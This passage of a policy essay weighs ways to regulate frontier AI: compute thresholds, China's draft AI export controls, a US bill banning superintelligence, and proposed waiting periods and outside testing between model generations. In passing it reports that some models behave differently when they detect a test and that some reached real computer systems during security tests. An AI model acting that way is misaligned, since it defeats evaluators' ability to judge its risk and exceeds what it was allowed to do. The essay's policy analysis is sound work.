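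### The case for a crude number

Lennart Heim and Leonie Koessler defended such limits in *Training Compute Thresholds* (2024). They want governments to use training compute as a first filter to pick out models that deserve a closer look, but not as the only basis for deciding what a developer must do about them. The main advantage of compute is that governments can apply the filter before training starts, because companies plan how much computing they will use, whereas nobody can test a model for dangerous abilities until it exists. Compute is also fairly cheap to measure, and a threshold spares universities and small companies, which cannot afford to reach it.

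Sara Hooker, a computer scientist then at the AI company Cohere, argued in *On the Limits of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy* (2024) that the relation between computing power and risk is too uncertain and changes too fast for a fixed number to work. V3 supports this, but her objection is weaker against a limit used as a filter than against one used as a ban. The AI Act lets the Commission add a model that falls below the limit, and lets a developer argue that a model above it poses no such risk. An error in either direction leads to some testing or some delay, provided that officials notice it.

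A fixed limit also has a problem that is harder to fix. As chips get cheaper, more companies will exceed it. Iyngkarran Kumar and Sam Manning forecast in *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (2025) that developers will have trained between 103 and 306 models using more than 10^25 operations by the end of 2028. If regulators can examine only about fifteen a year, they will want to raise the limit. But if methods keep improving at the rate Ho and colleagues estimated, an ability that takes 10^25 operations today will take 10^24 in a little over two years, and regulators would have to lower the limit to keep covering it.

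Regulators who want to see new dangers first could set the compute limit relative to the largest models, which Kumar and Manning expect would cover 14 to 16 models a year. But no single limit can also keep criminals from using a dangerous capability that already exists, because the models that have it will keep getting smaller. For that, regulators need to test models for the capability itself.

### China's list of technologies

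China has tried to draw the line by listing the technologies it would restrict. On 16 October 2026 its commerce ministry proposed export controls on 23 AI technologies, including some that involve models, agents and computing clusters, as AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026) reports. A company would need permission to deploy a restricted model on computers abroad, but not to let foreigners use it through a website, an app or a programming interface. The draft also exempts technology that is already public and promises simpler licensing for open-source exports. Until the ministry finishes the list, exporters of the listed technologies have to register first, according to ChinaTalk's *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* (2026).

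The list avoids treating AI as one thing, the mistake Toner warned about. The ministry said most AI technology would remain free to export. But a list works only if officials can recognise the important technologies in advance and the field changes slowly enough for them to keep up. If the next big advance comes from an unlisted method, that method may leave the country before the ministry adds it. If progress comes from many small improvements, officials will be tempted to list more and more of them, and Chinese companies could lose foreign customers while waiting for licences.

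The exemption for online access also has a drawback. Foreign companies could train their models on a Chinese model's answers, as Anthropic has accused Chinese companies of doing with Claude. China and the United States have both protected model files more carefully than online access, probably because online access earns money.

### A ban on superintelligence

In September 2026, Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced a bill that would draw the legal line based on what AI can do. It would ban superintelligence, pause advanced AI development and create a federal department to regulate AI, according to ABC News' *Sen. Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence, create Dept. of AI* (2026). The bill has not become law.

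*The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, Sanders and Casar's summary of the bill, defines superintelligence as a system that can "match or exceed human cognitive performance" across a broad range of tasks, or that someone could easily modify to do so. The definition also covers a system able to plan and carry out the disempowerment of humanity. A company that broke the ban would face a "corporate death penalty", and a person would face up to 20 years in prison. Sanders and Casar compare these penalties to the ones for unlawfully developing nuclear weapons.

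Like AI capability, uranium enrichment increases gradually, but an inspector can measure whether a sample is at 5 per cent or 90. Nobody has a similar instrument for measuring whether AI matches a broad range of human abilities. The best models of late 2026 outdo most people at mathematics and hacking, but Epoch AI found that none met its standards for ordinary office work. Whether they match human performance therefore depends on which tasks a court counts. The meaning of "super intelligence" is not settled either, since the Trump administration's November rule on chips uses the term for technology that Nvidia's customers already own.

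The bill also bans systems with certain "precursor" traits, to stop development before superintelligence arrives. Reason's *Bernie Sanders’ ‘superintelligence’ ban would criminalize today’s AI* (2026) objects that, by the sponsors' own account, AI already in use has those traits. The objection has some force, because Sanders and Casar's summary gives unauthorised cyberattacks as an example of a dangerous capability, and several companies' models reached real computer systems during security tests last summer. Supporters could answer that a warning sign is only useful if it appears early. In November Casar gave priority to a narrower ban on recursive self-improvement, which would still require someone to decide when an AI system has gone from helping programmers to doing the programming itself.

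Sanders and Casar's approach makes most sense if AI may cross a point after which nobody can correct a mistake. In that case, a ban years too early is much better than one a week too late. If no such point exists, the ban would give up a lot of useful medicine and science and send researchers to countries without a ban, as Toner in 2019 expected badly aimed controls to do. The bill makes it American policy to seek similar bans abroad, and without those bans it would stop only developers within reach of American law.

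### Tests and waiting periods

Dario Amodei would rather regulate the step from one model to the next. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026), he proposed that Congress require risk assessments and outside testing, put evaluators inside the leading laboratories, and let the government block risky training. He opposes a general pause, but his proposal would also make a company wait, perhaps 60 to 90 days, before using a much stronger model to help build its successor.

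The wait would matter most if self-improvement accelerated. In the fastest case in the earlier table of doublings, each doubling takes three-quarters as long as the one before, and the first five take 37 months. Suppose that each doubling is one new model and that a company makes no progress during a 90-day wait. The four waits between the five models would bring the total to about 49 months, and the fifth doubling would take almost seven months instead of four. However fast the research became, the company could not build more than about four generations a year. In practice it would keep working with its older models during the wait, so the delay would be shorter.

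But the law would have to define "much stronger". A company could train ten models, each 15 per cent better than the last, and the tenth would be three and a half times as good as the first even though no model was much stronger than the one before it. To prevent this, the law would have to compare each new model with the last one that went through the wait. It would also need an agreed measure of strength, but pretraining loss and general capability indices have given very different pictures of progress in 2026.

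The proposal assumes that danger builds over months and that evaluators can find it in time. If a model became dangerous during training, a wait after training would come too late, and only the power to block the run would help. Officials would then have to decide before the model existed, probably based on how much computing the company planned to use. Evaluators could also miss the danger, since some models behave differently when they detect a test.

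If AI keeps improving without any jump, the drawback of Amodei's plan would be lost time. China's models have trailed America's by about seven months on average. Two 90-day waits a year could use up most of that lead unless Chinese companies also waited. The plan therefore needs either an agreement with China or chip controls that slow Chinese companies at least as much as the waits slow American ones.

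Axios' *AI leaders beg* (2026) reports that Sacks called the plan "regulatory capture", meaning that large companies would use regulation to shut out smaller ones. Anthropic could afford evaluators more easily than a start-up. A high compute limit would address much of this objection by exempting nearly all start-ups, but it would also exempt a small company that found a way to train a dangerous model with much less compute.
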